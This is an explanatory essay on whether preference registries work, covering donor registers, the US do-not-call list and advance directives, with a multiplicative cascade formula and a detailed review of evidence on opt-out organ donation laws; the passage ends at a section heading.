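# Do preference registries work? Organ donation, do-not-call lists, advance directives and AI opt-outs

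## What a preference registry is and what it means for one to work

A preference registry is a shared record of people's wishes that others ought to consult before they act. People record their wishes, often years in advance, for strangers to look up when they need them, such as a nurse whose patient is dying, a company about to call a phone number, or an ambulance crew at a bedside. Organ donor registers, do-not-call lists and advance directives (documents stating what medical care people would want if they could no longer speak for themselves) are the long-established kinds. Newer ones let people object to companies selling their personal data, or ask AI developers not to train on their work or imitate their face and voice.

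The recipient is whoever has to look up the wish and follow it. It may be a hospital, a telemarketer or an AI developer, and is usually a stranger to the person who registered. The default is what happens to people who register nothing. Silence counts as refusal in an opt-in system and as consent in an opt-out system, so the registry matters most to willing people in the first and to objectors in the second.

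### Three long-established kinds

Donor registers record people's decisions about donating their organs and tissue after death, for use by the hospital team or, in the United States, the organ procurement organisation, which arranges donations in a region. The Michigan Legislature's *Public Health Code* requires that organisation to make a reasonable search of the secretary of state's records and of any donor registry it knows of in the patient's area. In England and Northern Ireland, staff check the NHS Organ Donor Register in every potential case, according to the Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023), the regulator's guidance for people who seek consent. The law there treats most adults who recorded no decision as willing to donate, a rule known as deemed consent. American states use opt-in, and the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Adopt the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act* (2007)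 contains the model statute on which many of their laws rest. Under that statute, recording no decision does not count as a refusal, and others can make the gift after the death, beginning with the person's health care agent and then the spouse.

Do-not-call lists hold the telephone numbers of people who do not want sales calls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has run the US list since 2003. The list goes to telemarketers and the companies that hire them, who must remove newly listed numbers from their own call lists at least every 31 days, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Some callers, including charities and political campaigns, are exempt. They may still get the full list for free, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees* (2026). The system is opt-out,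 so a household that does not register has in effect agreed to sales calls from live callers, though recorded sales calls need written permission either way.

Patients use advance directives to tell doctors, nurses and paramedics what care they want, or whom they trust to decide. *Advance Care Planning* (2019), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two main forms. A living will sets out the treatment a person would accept or refuse in given circumstances, such as tube feeding. A health care power of attorney names someone to make the decisions instead. Seriously ill patients may also have a POLST form, a medical order that a clinician signs and that an ambulance crew can act on at once. If a patient has written nothing, relatives and doctors usually decide, and in an emergency the crew will normally try to keep the patient alive. A directive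 that is only kept at home is not part of a registry. In November 2018, fourteen states had an active registry of directives, POLST forms or both. Elsewhere, the document might be in a hospital's electronic records, a lawyer's office or the patient's home.

### Why a long list proves little

The easiest figure for a registry's operator to publish is the number of entries. The American do-not-call list held 258,515,050 active registrations on September 30, 2025, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025). That total is good evidence that Americans dislike sales calls, but poor evidence that the calls stopped.

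The entries on the do-not-call list are telephone numbers, and one person may list several. The FTC removes a number only if its owner asks or if it has been disconnected and reassigned, so a disconnected number that nobody has taken over stays on the list. Registrations do not expire, since Congress dropped the planned five-year limit in 2008. Under these rules the total can hardly fall, whatever telemarketers do. Between 2021 and 2025 it rose by about 14 million, while the number of organisations accessing the list fell from 12,107 to 9,725, by the FTC's count. Some of that decline may only mean that there are fewer telemarketing firms, but the registration total would not show that access had declined at all.

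Donor registers have a different problem. Only about three Americans in a thousand die in circumstances that allow organ donation, so most entries are never used. In England, the law would have assumed consent even if a person who registered a yes had registered nothing. A registered yes may well influence a hesitant family, but some of those donations would have happened anyway, and a count of registered donors can't distinguish them from the donations that depended on registration.

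### Four rates and a formula

A more useful measure tracks wishes from the people who hold them to the moment of decision and counts how many are lost along the way. Health researchers have long measured medical services this way. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* begins its history of the method with a 1978 paper in which T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization objected to judging a service by how many people it could reach, and proposed measuring several stages between its availability and its continued use. The method is now called a coverage cascade. *Recommendations for Using Health Service Coverage Cascades to Measure Effective Coverage* reports that a group convened by the World Health Organization and UNICEF has recommended it as a standard.

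For a preference registry, three rates make up the cascade. The registration rate is the share of people holding a wish who have recorded it. The retrieval rate is the share of recorded wishes that the recipient sees when deciding. The honouring rate is the share of the wishes seen that the recipient follows. Multiplied together they give the share of all wishes that come true by way of the registry:

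*share of wishes met through the registry = registration × retrieval × honouring*

This still flatters the registry, because some of those wishes would have come true anyway. NHS Organ Donation's *What is the opt out system in England?* advises people to tell their families what they want even if they never register, and a family that knows can pass the wish on. A telemarketer might never have rung a given number in the first place. So a fourth figure is necessary, the baseline rate: the share of cases in which people would have got what they wanted without any record. The registry's own effect is then:

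*effect of the registry = registration × retrieval × (honouring − baseline)*

The second formula comes from comparing outcomes with and without the registry. Without it, every wish has the baseline chance of being honoured. With it, the chance is the honouring rate for wishes that recipients see and stays at the baseline for wishes that were never recorded or whose record was never found, so only the wishes that recipients see contribute to the difference.

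Suppose 1,000 people hold a wish and 60% of them register it, which gives 600 records. Recipients find half of the records (300) and follow 80% of those, so 240 wishes, or 24% of the total, come true through the registry. But suppose also that 40% of wishes would have come true with no record. That includes 120 of the 300 people whose records were found, so the registry made the difference for the other 120, or 12% of the thousand. The totals for all 1,000 people show the same gain of 120, since 520 wishes come true with the registry (240 through it and 280, or 40%, of the remaining 700) and 400 would without it.

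In this example, the headline registration figure is 60% but the effect is only 12%, even though no single step looks disastrous. Some improvements would also help more than others. Raising registration from 60% to 90% would lift the effect to 18%, while making every record findable would lift it to 24% with no new sign-ups. If recipients found only one record in twenty, even universal registration would bring the effect to no more than 2%. Sriram (2026), in *Compounding, not adding*, makes the same point about programmes to prevent deaths in childbirth. When stages multiply, a near-zero rate at any one of them caps the result, however good the rest are.

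The effect can also be negative, if people whose records are found end up worse off than they would have been with no record. An official in one state told GAO that ambulance crews might think a wallet card means the patient refuses resuscitation, when it only means that a directive or POLST form exists somewhere. If they did, a patient who wanted resuscitation would be safer without the card.

For registers that accept both a yes and a no, this calculation has to be done separately for each. Under the Human Tissue Authority's code, a recorded refusal stops the donation unless the family knows that the person later changed their mind. A recorded consent only permits the donation, and the family's views strongly influence whether it proceeds. The honouring rate for one choice is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the other. The baselines also differ, because deemed consent already favours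 the yes.

### When the rates depend on one another

Multiplying the rates is exact if they all come from the same group of people, with retrieval measured only among those who registered and honouring only among those whose records were found. Researchers rarely have such data. They may take the registration rate from a survey, the retrieval rate from one hospital and the honouring rate from another source. Multiplying these figures assumes that the rates are independent, so that people who register are no easier or harder to serve at the later steps than anyone else.

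There are decent reasons to doubt this. Sriram argues that in maternal health the same women face several obstacles, being poor, living far from a clinic and then reaching one without the staff or blood to treat them. The argument rests on selected cases, but something similar seems likely for registries. Officials and published articles that GAO consulted described language barriers in filling out directives, and staff in one health system who could not open records in another. If so, a patient who reads the form easily and always uses the same hospital is more likely both to have a directive and to have it found. A retrieval rate from a broader group of patients would be too low for such people, and a rate from a well-run hospital would be too high for most others.

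The baseline raises the same difficulty, with larger consequences. People who register may also be the ones who have told their spouse and their doctor. In the invented example, suppose that 70% of the 300 people whose records turned up would have got their wish without the registry, while the average for the whole thousand stayed at 40%. The registry would still deliver 24% of wishes, but its own effect would drop from 12% to 3%.

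Registries count the people who signed up, but nobody keeps a list of people who have a firm view and never told anyone. HIV care has the same gap, because its cascade should start with everyone infected, including people who have never had a test. Medland, McMahon and colleagues (2015), in *The HIV care cascade*, reviewed 13 cascades and found that seven estimated this number, each with different data and methods. Surveys can ask people about their wishes, though not about infections they don't know they have. But people may form a wish on the spot to answer a question and might never have acted on it, so a registration rate is only as reliable as the survey used to estimate how many people hold a wish.

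### What makes a recipient comply

The rates show where wishes get lost. Why they get lost depends a good deal on the recipient's situation, especially whether the recipient gains by ignoring the wish, whether the person who registered it can see a breach, and whether anyone punishes one.

Telemarketers who ignore the do-not-call list have more people to sell to, and the FTC notes that internet telephony lets callers ring cheaply from anywhere in the world, so they need very few sales to make a profit. This motive affects whether they retrieve the list as well as whether they honour it. A telemarketer can decline to download the list, whereas a paramedic who misses an advance directive probably could not find it. Both are failures of retrieval, but a better database would help only the paramedic. A transplant service has more mixed incentives. Overriding a refusal would provide organs for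 patients who need them, but it would also damage the trust on which the supply of organs depends. The Human Tissue Authority tells staff not to proceed, even where the law allows donation, if the risk to public confidence might outweigh the benefit.

People can detect breaches much more easily with some registries than with others. A household on the do-not-call list learns of an unwanted call when the phone rings, but often not who called, because callers can fake the displayed number. It may also mistake a lawful call for a breach. A seller may call a listed customer for 18 months after a purchase, and the FTC reports that many people think such calls break the rules. Staff may consult a donor register while the patient is alive, but the patient is dead before anyone removes the organs or decides to leave them. An advance directive takes effect only when its author can no longer make decisions.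 In both cases, only relatives and staff are left to notice a breach, and they may be the people who wanted the record set aside.

Even a single register can be enforced unevenly. By 2025 the FTC had filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted telemarketing calls, roughly eight a year since the list began, against callers who can hide their names and countries. British law on organs is far stricter, but only in protecting people who haven't consented to donation. Under the Human Tissue Act, anyone who removes organs without appropriate consent risks prison, unless they reasonably believed they had it. Staff who decide against taking a registered donor's organs break no law, and the Human Tissue Authority's code lists no offence for it, because consent permits donation without requiring it.

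## Deciding what silence means in organ donation

The modern debate over donation defaults began in 2003, when Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, two behavioural scientists at Columbia University, compared opt-in and opt-out rules in an online experiment and across European countries. Their results persuaded many people that treating silence as consent could relieve the shortage of organs, but later researchers have found that much harder to show.

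In the experiment, 161 people answered a question about becoming an organ donor. One group imagined moving to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up, and could confirm or change that status. A second group imagined a state where people were donors unless they declined, and a third had to choose with no default. Under opt-in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% of those who had to choose. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap. The third group answered much like the opt-out group, which suggests that the opt-in rule lowered consent more than the opt-out rule raised it. But the participants were bulletin-board users answering a hypothetical question, so the results are weak evidence about a whole country.

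Johnson and Goldstein then compared eleven European countries. The share of people counted as willing donors ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands among the four opt-in countries, and from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria among the seven opt-out countries. The opt-in figures count people who signed up, while the opt-out figures count everybody who did not object, including people who had never thought about it. Readers often miss this difference. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioural scientist Dan Ariely saying that a chart of these figures shows the percentage of people willing to donate, and then that it shows different levels of donation.

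They estimated a much smaller effect on actual donations. Using data from 1991 to 2001, and adjusting for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion, they put the rate at 14.1 deceased donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out. The donation rate was therefore about a sixth higher under opt-out, compared with a consent rate about six times as high.

### Why a default changes the answer

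Johnson and Goldstein suggested three reasons why people stay with a default. People may read it as advice from the government. Accepting it takes no effort, whereas changing it can mean finding a form and thinking about one's own death. People may also see switching as a loss of their current status, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains. All three reasons make most sense if people have no settled view until someone asks them, as Johnson and Goldstein (2004) argue in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*.

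Defaults also influence choices outside organ donation. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019), a review of the donation evidence, cites a meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues that pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. Roughly, if 50 people in 100 would pick an option when it was not the default, about 75 would pick it when it was. Some studies found no reliable effect, and in two, making an option the default led fewer people to choose it.

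Steffel and colleagues found four survey experiments on organ donation. In three of them, people were between 24% and 95% more likely to consent under opt-out. The range depends partly on how "don't know" answers were counted. In a Dutch experiment with 2,069 adults, the gap was 64% when these answers counted as accepting the default and 24% when they were excluded. In the fourth experiment, 4,005 British adults could go on to the official donor register. Opt-out wording raised consent by 53%, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed a registration.

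Whether a default carries out people's wishes or shapes them depends on why they stay silent. If they stay silent because forms are a nuisance, an opt-out rule mostly lets willing people become donors without the paperwork. If they stay silent because they take the rule as advice, some of the consent comes from the rule itself. Relatives face the same uncertainty at the hospital when they have to guess what a silent person wanted.

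### Comparing countries with different rules

Most studies of actual donation compare countries that have opt-out laws with countries that do not. *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation* (Abadie and Gay, 2004 working paper, published as an article in 2006) covers 22 countries from 1993 to 2002. (Researchers usually call deemed consent "presumed consent".) Opt-out countries had 17.29 deceased donors per million people a year and opt-in countries had 14.19, but the difference was not statistically significant. After Abadie and Gay adjusted for national income or health spending, religion, legal system, and deaths from road accidents and strokes (the most common causes of death among donors), the rate was 25% to 30% higher in opt-out countries, and the difference was significant.

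One worry is that generous countries may be more inclined to pass opt-out laws. Abadie and Gay tested this by adding blood donation to their analysis as a measure of public generosity, and the estimated effect of the law rose slightly. Comparing each country with itself over time would have been more convincing, but they could not do this because only Sweden changed its law during the period they studied.

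Steffel and colleagues collected 14 studies of this kind and put the average advantage of opt-out countries at roughly 30%. They call the advantage consistent, but their table lists three studies that found no reliable difference and five that made no statistical adjustment. One of those five compared a single American hospital with a single Austrian one. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) covers 26 countries from 2002 to 2022 and links opt-out laws to about nine more transplants from deceased donors per million people a year. That figure counts organs, and one donor can supply several.

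Such comparisons are also hard to interpret because the type of law closely follows religion and legal tradition. In their data, ten of the 16 opt-out countries had Catholic majorities, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries, and all five common-law countries used opt-in. Statistical adjustment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the law from the effects of religion and legal tradition. The researchers suspect that religion influences which law a country chooses.

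### Following countries that switched

Comparing a country before and after its switch avoids much of this problem, because its religion and legal tradition hardly change in the few years around a new law. Early studies of this type reported large increases, such as a rough doubling of kidney donations in Belgium after it switched in 1986. But they did not separate the law's effect from the general growth of transplantation, and a donation rate that is already rising will be higher after almost any date.

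Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, tried to remove that trend. They could use only five of the 39 opt-out countries they started with: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Most of the others had switched before reliable international records began in the mid-1990s. In a few, hospitals already presumed consent before the law was passed, so its date did not mark a change in practice.

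For each of the five countries, the researchers modelled the odds that a person would become a deceased donor in a given year, and checked whether those odds departed from the country's trend after the switch. The odds rose by 2.7% a year on average whatever the law, and fell by about 20% during the pandemic. After the switch they were 1.7% lower than the trend, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the same data, was roughly 160 to 1 in favour of the model that ignored the law. The researchers also found no sign that donations climbed faster in later years, as they might if a new default needs time to work.

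This is fairly strong evidence against a large average effect, but the model fits a single shift to five very different countries. It also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of anything else that happened around the time of a switch.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison group. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in countries that kept opt-in from the change in countries that switched. If a switching country went from 15 donors per million to 18 while similar opt-in countries went from 15 to 17, the estimated effect of the law would be one extra donor per million, not three. The design is "staggered" because countries switched in different years, and the estimator allows for this. The estimate depends on the assumption that, after adjustment for national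 income and road deaths, both groups would have changed in parallel without the new law.

One study covered 24 countries from 2000 to 2023, six of which switched from opt-in to opt-out while 18 kept opt-in throughout. On average the switch added 1.21 deceased donors per million people a year, a 7% increase that was not statistically significant (P = 0.213, 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to 3.12). Living donors, who give a kidney or part of their liver, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29% (P = 0.026, interval from −8.63 to −0.55). Total donors fell by 3.38 per million, which was not significant either.

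| Country | Opt-out began | Change in deceased donors per million | Change in living donors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (P < 0.05).*

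The average for deceased donors hides large differences between countries. Argentina and Wales each gained about five per million, and England lost more than three. Each country counts equally, so Wales affects the result as much as England, which has many times its population. All six estimates for living donors are negative, but only three are significant on their own, and those are for the three countries that switched during the pandemic. Comparing them with other countries over the same years removes the effect of a shock that hit everyone alike, but not of one that hit some health systems harder than others. The researchers found effects in the same direction when they excluded 2020 to 2023, but this also excludes all the data from after the English, Dutch and Scottish switches. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, a study of England and the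 Netherlands, addresses the problem by comparing consent rates in 2017–2019 with those in 2022–2025.

The estimates also depend a good deal on which countries and years are included. An earlier version of the same research, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2024), *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults*, covered 33 countries up to 2019, seven of which switched. In that version, deceased donors rose by an estimated 2.79 per million, or 18%, a highly significant gain. Living donors fell by 3.56 per million, or 62% of a much lower starting rate than in the later version. The loss of living donors appears in both versions, but in the later one the gain in deceased donors is less than half as large and no longer significant.

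### Why living donors might fall

A fall in living donors would seriously affect kidney patients. Living donors provide about 39% of kidney transplants worldwide, and their kidneys last longer. Ten-year survival averages 90%, against 75% for kidneys from deceased donors, according to *Opt-out organ donation policies are reducing the amount of living donors* (2025), an announcement by the University of Nottingham, which took part in the research.

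Güntürkün and colleagues call the fall crowding out. They propose that people under an opt-out rule believe it has solved the shortage, and so feel less need to give an organ themselves. They tested this in one survey and three randomised experiments. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to donate to a close relative, a friend, a distant relative, an acquaintance or a stranger.

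The survey compared 210 Germans, who live under opt-in, with 225 Austrians, who live under opt-out. The researchers told them their own country's rule and the share of people who counted as donors there, 36% in Germany and 99.5% in Austria. The Austrians were more inclined to think there were enough organs, by about two-thirds of a point, and less willing to donate to anyone outside the close family, by a third to half a point. Willingness to donate to close family was the same in both countries. But Germans and Austrians may differ in other ways, so the survey can't show that the rule caused these differences.

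In the first experiment, 1,721 participants imagined a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out rule, assigned at random, in which either 15% or 85% of people were registered donors. Opt-out made participants less willing to help people outside their close family, but the effect was clear only when registration was high. Whether they believed there were enough organs depended mainly on the registration rate. This suggests that a government may discourage living donors by advertising near-universal consent.

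Next, 1,582 Germans read about an opt-in system with 40% of people registered or an opt-out system with 99%, with or without a passage on organ shortages. Reading about opt-out raised the belief that supply was sufficient by 0.82 points. Mentioning the shortage lowered it by 0.32 points and made people somewhat more willing to donate to a stranger. The last experiment took place in Switzerland, a year before the planned introduction of opt-out. Its 1,225 participants read a realistic account, in which opt-out would not end the shortage, an optimistic account, or no account. The realistic account reduced the belief that supply was sufficient, but willingness to donate was almost identical in the three groups. The researchers report an indirect benefit, which they estimated statistically through the change in belief.

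The experiments make the mechanism believable but probably can't account for a 29% fall. The effects on willingness are small, and no participant had to undergo surgery. The experiments also found little or no effect on donations to close family, and the researchers report that altruistic donations made up only about 10% of living kidney donations in the UK in 2019–20 and 7% in the United States in 2021. Even if every altruistic donor had dropped out, the total would have fallen by about a tenth at most. That category may be narrower than the one in the experiments, which included friends and distant relatives, but a tenth is still far below 29%.

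Felder and Abbasi offer a different explanation, in which relatives respond to the real supply of organs. Let *u* be the patient's benefit from a transplant, *l* the donor's loss, *α* the weight the donor gives to the patient's benefit (between 0 and 1), and *p* the patient's chance of a kidney from a deceased donor. A relative donates if

*αu − l ≥ p × αu*, or equivalently *αu(1 − p) ≥ l*.

A better chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor therefore makes a living donation less worthwhile. To estimate the size of this effect, the two economists used variation in deaths from accidents and violence, which increase the supply of deceased donors' kidneys but should have little direct influence on whether someone gives a kidney to a sister. Each extra kidney from a deceased donor reduced living donations by 0.36. On that estimate, they predict that the Swiss switch to opt-out will still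 produce a net gain of 39 kidneys a year, adding 6.9 deceased-donor kidney transplants per million people and removing 2.5 living ones.

The two accounts do not fit together well. A gain of 1.21 deceased donors per million would supply about two kidneys, which at a rate of 0.36 should reduce living donors by less than one per million, not 4.59. Nor can a larger supply explain why living donors fell in England, where deceased donors fell too. Either mistaken beliefs reduce living donation much more than real supply does, or the estimate of 4.59 reflects something besides the law. The second seems at least as likely, because the estimate rests on six switching countries, three of which switched during the pandemic. The evidence that some crowding out happens is stronger than the evidence for its size.

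### Where the extra consents go

A rule that raises consent from 15% to 98% produces few additional donors, largely because few deaths allow donation. Most deceased donors are patients whose brains have died while a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Steffel and colleagues cite a generous estimate of 40,000 suitable deaths a year in the United States, and a stricter one of 14,000 that accounts for medical exclusions. An opt-out law adds tens of millions of people to the list of presumed donors but doesn't increase the number of suitable deaths.

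Within the group, the default decides only the cases in which neither the patient nor the family has a clear view. Dallacker and colleagues cite a calculation that moving from opt-in to opt-out would by itself raise organ recovery by 0% to 5% if hospitals follow families' preferences. In most countries, staff consult the family, and relatives can refuse. Austria is the usual example of a country that applies its law without asking them.

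A default could still influence what relatives decide, and Abadie and Gay built a model to show how. Each person gains some value *v* from donating, which may be negative, and registering has a small downside *c*, such as the discomfort of thinking about death. Relatives know whether the person registered but have only a rough impression of *v*, given by *z = v + ε*, where *ε* is random error. Under opt-in, people who want to donate can register, so relatives take silence as weak evidence that the person didn't want to, and agree only if their impression is clearly favourable. Under opt-out, people who object can register, so relatives take silence as weak evidence of willingness, and agree unless their impression is clearly unfavourable.

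In their numerical example, *v* and *ε* are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and *c* is 0.25. Relatives of a silent person then consent if *z* is above 0.42 under opt-in, but above −0.42 under opt-out. About 18% of people register under either rule, and donation rises from 44% under opt-in to 56% under opt-out. Many people with strong wishes never register because they expect their families to know already. Abadie and Gay note that under other assumptions, opt-out doesn't raise donation or even lowers it.

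The loss is a real possibility because opt-out also reduces how many people explicitly say yes. Steffel and colleagues report that people in EU countries with opt-out laws were less likely to register a wish to donate. Silence under opt-out may reassure a family more than silence under opt-in, but it reassures them less than a signed card. In experiments, people regarded presumed consent as a weaker sign of someone's wishes than a stated choice. For this reason Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers on the five-country study, suggests in the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* that people should have to answer yes or no when they apply for a driving licence or identity card.

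The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. *Opt In?* (Chan, Gupta and Xu, 2026) combined data from many countries with a large laboratory experiment. It found that donation rose after an opt-out law only where the authorities enforced the law strictly and limited the family's veto. After weaker laws, donation changed little or fell. In the laboratory, opt-in did at least as well as opt-out unless registering was costly and the family had almost no power to overrule the default.

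Hospitals account for the rest. Somebody has to notice that a patient could become a donor, keep the organs healthy, approach the family and arrange the operation. In the United States, which kept opt-in throughout, a campaign to make organ procurement organisations more efficient coincided with a rise in the share of medically eligible patients who became donors, from 57% in 2004 to 73% in 2012. That relative increase of 28% is about the size of the effect that Abadie and Gay attribute to opt-out.

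### What Spain did differently

Spain's opt-out law does not seem to explain why the country has the highest donation rate in the world, though advocates of opt-out often point to Spain. The law passed in 1979, and Dallacker and colleagues note that donation only began to rise ten years later, after the country had introduced a transplant coordination network and education programmes. It is hard to see why the rise would have taken a decade if the law had caused it.

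Abadie and Gay describe three parts of the Spanish system. Independent coordination teams approach the families, so the doctors who treated the patient and the surgeons who need the organs do not have to. The state reimburses hospitals for procuring organs. A network with national, regional and hospital levels manages the process. None of this requires an opt-out law, and Spanish coordinators do not use the power their law gives them to proceed without the family's approval.

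But Spain doesn't fully explain the differences between countries. When Abadie and Gay removed it from their sample, the adjusted advantage of opt-out countries remained large and significant. The delay shows that an opt-out law can exist for years without raising donation. It doesn't prove that the law was useless once the network existed, because both were in place during the years of growth.

Living donation in Spain is relatively low, and doctors seem to be part of the reason, as well as donors. Felder and Abbasi cite a survey in which 83.4% of patients on the waiting list had not heard from their doctors that a living donor was an option. Most of the doctors thought the supply from deceased donors was sufficient.

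### The case that remains for opt-out

Defenders of opt-out have a good reply to the recent studies. The evidence comes from very few countries, and the two main studies share two of them, Argentina and Wales. They leave out Belgium, Austria and most other early adopters, where older studies reported the largest gains, because nobody kept comparable records at the time. The apparent findings of "no effect" are also imprecise. The upper end of the 2025 interval, 3.12 extra donors per million, would be an increase of about 19%, more than Johnson and Goldstein estimated in 2003. Even the central estimate of 1.21 would mean about 73 more donors a year in a country of 60 million, and perhaps 200 transplants. The objection about imprecision is weaker against the five-country study, whose range stops at a 3.5% rise, but only if one average shift fairly describes five different countries.

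Transplants also rose in some countries that kept opt-in. In Felder and Abbasi's data, they rose fastest in the United States, where, according to Steffel and colleagues, opioid deaths had greatly increased the number of eligible donors. If a comparison group gives such countries heavy weight, an opt-out law that worked could appear to have failed.

Opt-out laws also tend to arrive with other reforms. When the UK considered opt-out in 2008, its Organ Donation Taskforce estimated the set-up cost at about £45 million, including a public awareness campaign and a secure database. Defenders can argue that an opt-out law is supposed to work this way, by giving governments a reason to spend the money. But the overlap also weakens the favourable cases, because nobody knows how much of the Welsh increase came from the default and how much from the publicity around it. If the accompanying measures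 have most of the effect, a country can adopt them and keep opt-in.

The defenders' most persuasive point may be that researchers have mostly tested weak laws. All six countries in the 2025 study began with a law that let families overrule the default, and only Slovakia and Argentina later tightened theirs. Chan and colleagues' findings suggest that a strict law could do better. A government therefore has to choose between a mild law that achieves little and a strict one that lets doctors take organs over the objections of grieving relatives.

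Even if opt-out produces no extra donors, it may record more people's wishes correctly. In a 1993 Gallup survey, which Abadie and Gay cite, 69% of Americans wanted to donate their organs but only 28% had given permission, so the opt-in rule misrepresented about 41 people in every 100. Under opt-out, the errors would be among the other 31, who were unwilling or unsure. If they opted out at the same rate as willing people had opted in, about 18 in every 100 Americans would be listed as donors without wanting to be. That is fewer errors, but Steffel and colleagues suggest that people may resent being wrongly listed as donors more than being wrongly left off.

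Objecting may also be harder for some people than for others. Brazil introduced opt-out donation in 1997 and had people record their decision when they got or renewed a driving licence, which many poor Brazilians did not have. Some people also feared that doctors would put collecting organs ahead of saving patients, and Brazil repealed the law a year later.

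## Getting people to register

Outside Brazil, too, sign-up depends on where and when people are asked, how much effort it takes and how much they benefit. Americans put tens of millions of numbers on the do-not-call list within weeks. A little over half of American adults have signed up as organ donors, and only about a third have an advance directive.

### The do-not-call rush

The US Do Not Call Registry opened on June 27, 2003, and people listed more than 10 million numbers in four days. By September 30, the day before enforcement began, the list held about 52 million, according to the FTC. The country had 166 million residential numbers at the time, and the FTC expected up to 60 million of them to be registered in the first year, according to destinationCRM's *A Call To End Them All*. The counts in the middle of this table come from the FTC's *Do Not Call Registrations* (2005), an FTC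 update that August and an FTC report from 2011.

| Date | Numbers on the list |
|---|---|
| After four days | more than 10 million |
| September 30, 2003 | 52.0 million |
| December 31, 2004 | 83.0 million |
| August 12, 2005 | 100.3 million |
| Late 2011 | more than 209 million |
| September 30, 2025 | 258.5 million |

The do-not-call registry gained a fifth of its current total in its first three months. Signing up was easy, and by the end of 2004, 66% of entries had come through a website, 22% by phone and 12% from state lists, whose members had already registered once. People who signed up also benefited directly and quickly. *3 out of 4 Registered for Do-Not-Call* (BetaNews, 2006) describes a Harris Poll in which 57% of adults reported being on the list in January 2004 and 76% two years later. About nine in ten of those on it had noticed fewer calls.

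News coverage raised do-not-call registrations only slightly. *Newspaper Reports and Consumer Choice* estimated that 1% more news reports raised registrations by 0.018%, so doubling the coverage would have added less than 2%. Reports had more effect if they printed the phone number and web address, or mentioned how many other people had registered. *Social Interaction, Observational Learning, and Privacy* (Goh, Hui and Png, 2008) studied household sign-ups between June and August 2003 and found that social contact did more than the news media to make people aware of the registry.

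### Who joined, and what happened to the others

Varian, Wallenberg and Woroch, in *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?*, matched the listed numbers, redacted for privacy, to information about the places they belonged to. They then compared counties using a grouped logit, a model for shares that must lie between 0 and 1. If *p* is the share of a county that signed up and the *x*s are county characteristics such as income, the model is

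ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

A positive *b* means sign-up was higher where that characteristic was higher. Sign-up was higher in counties with higher incomes and more education, and lower in counties with more Latino residents and more linguistic isolation. It didn't seem to depend on internet access, perhaps because people could also register by phone. These are county averages, so they don't prove that richer people within a county were more likely to join. The researchers also found that a state's own list took the place of the federal one unless the two merged, so the federal count understates demand in some states. In a later report to Congress, the FTC (2010) described outreach campaigns aimed at older people and Hispanic consumers.

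As people joined the do-not-call list, those who stayed off it may have received more sales calls. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, by Goh, Hui and Png, uses the delay before enforcement to test whether early registrations in a market predicted how many people signed up once enforcement had begun. From October 1, telemarketers had to stop calling people who had registered by August 31, while later registrations took effect after three months, according to a summary from Hui's university, HKUST (2017). A 1% increase in early registrations went with a 3.1% increase in later ones. In a market with 10,000 early registrations and 1,000 later ones, 100 more early registrations would therefore go with about 31 more later ones.

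Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, explains the likely mechanism. The people who registered first were the least interested in sales calls, so the remaining group was more profitable to call. Telemarketers then called that group more often, and some of the people they annoyed registered too.

The researchers inferred the extra calls from the extra registrations rather than counting calls. Copying between neighbours could produce a similar pattern but is an unlikely explanation, because the 2008 study found that copying weakened in socially mixed places, whereas the later effect was stronger in markets with a wider mix of education and race. The 2008 study also found that diverted calls mattered more than copying. That finding is harder to interpret because telemarketers had no duty to drop listed numbers until October, so either some had begun early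 or households expected the calls to shift.

If the mechanism is right, the formula for a registry's effect needs another term. It assumes that people whose wishes never reach the recipient keep the baseline chance of getting what they want. If the registry lowers their chance by *s*, then

*effect = registration × retrieval × (honouring − baseline) − (1 − registration × retrieval) × s*

In the invented example of 1,000 people, recipients saw 300 wishes and the registry's effect was 12%. If the other 700 people's chance of having their wishes followed fell from 40% to 35%, 35 of them would lose out and the effect would drop to 8.5%. Annoyed households would also join the list, so part of its growth could come from the nuisance it had shifted onto them.

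### Donors sign up when someone asks

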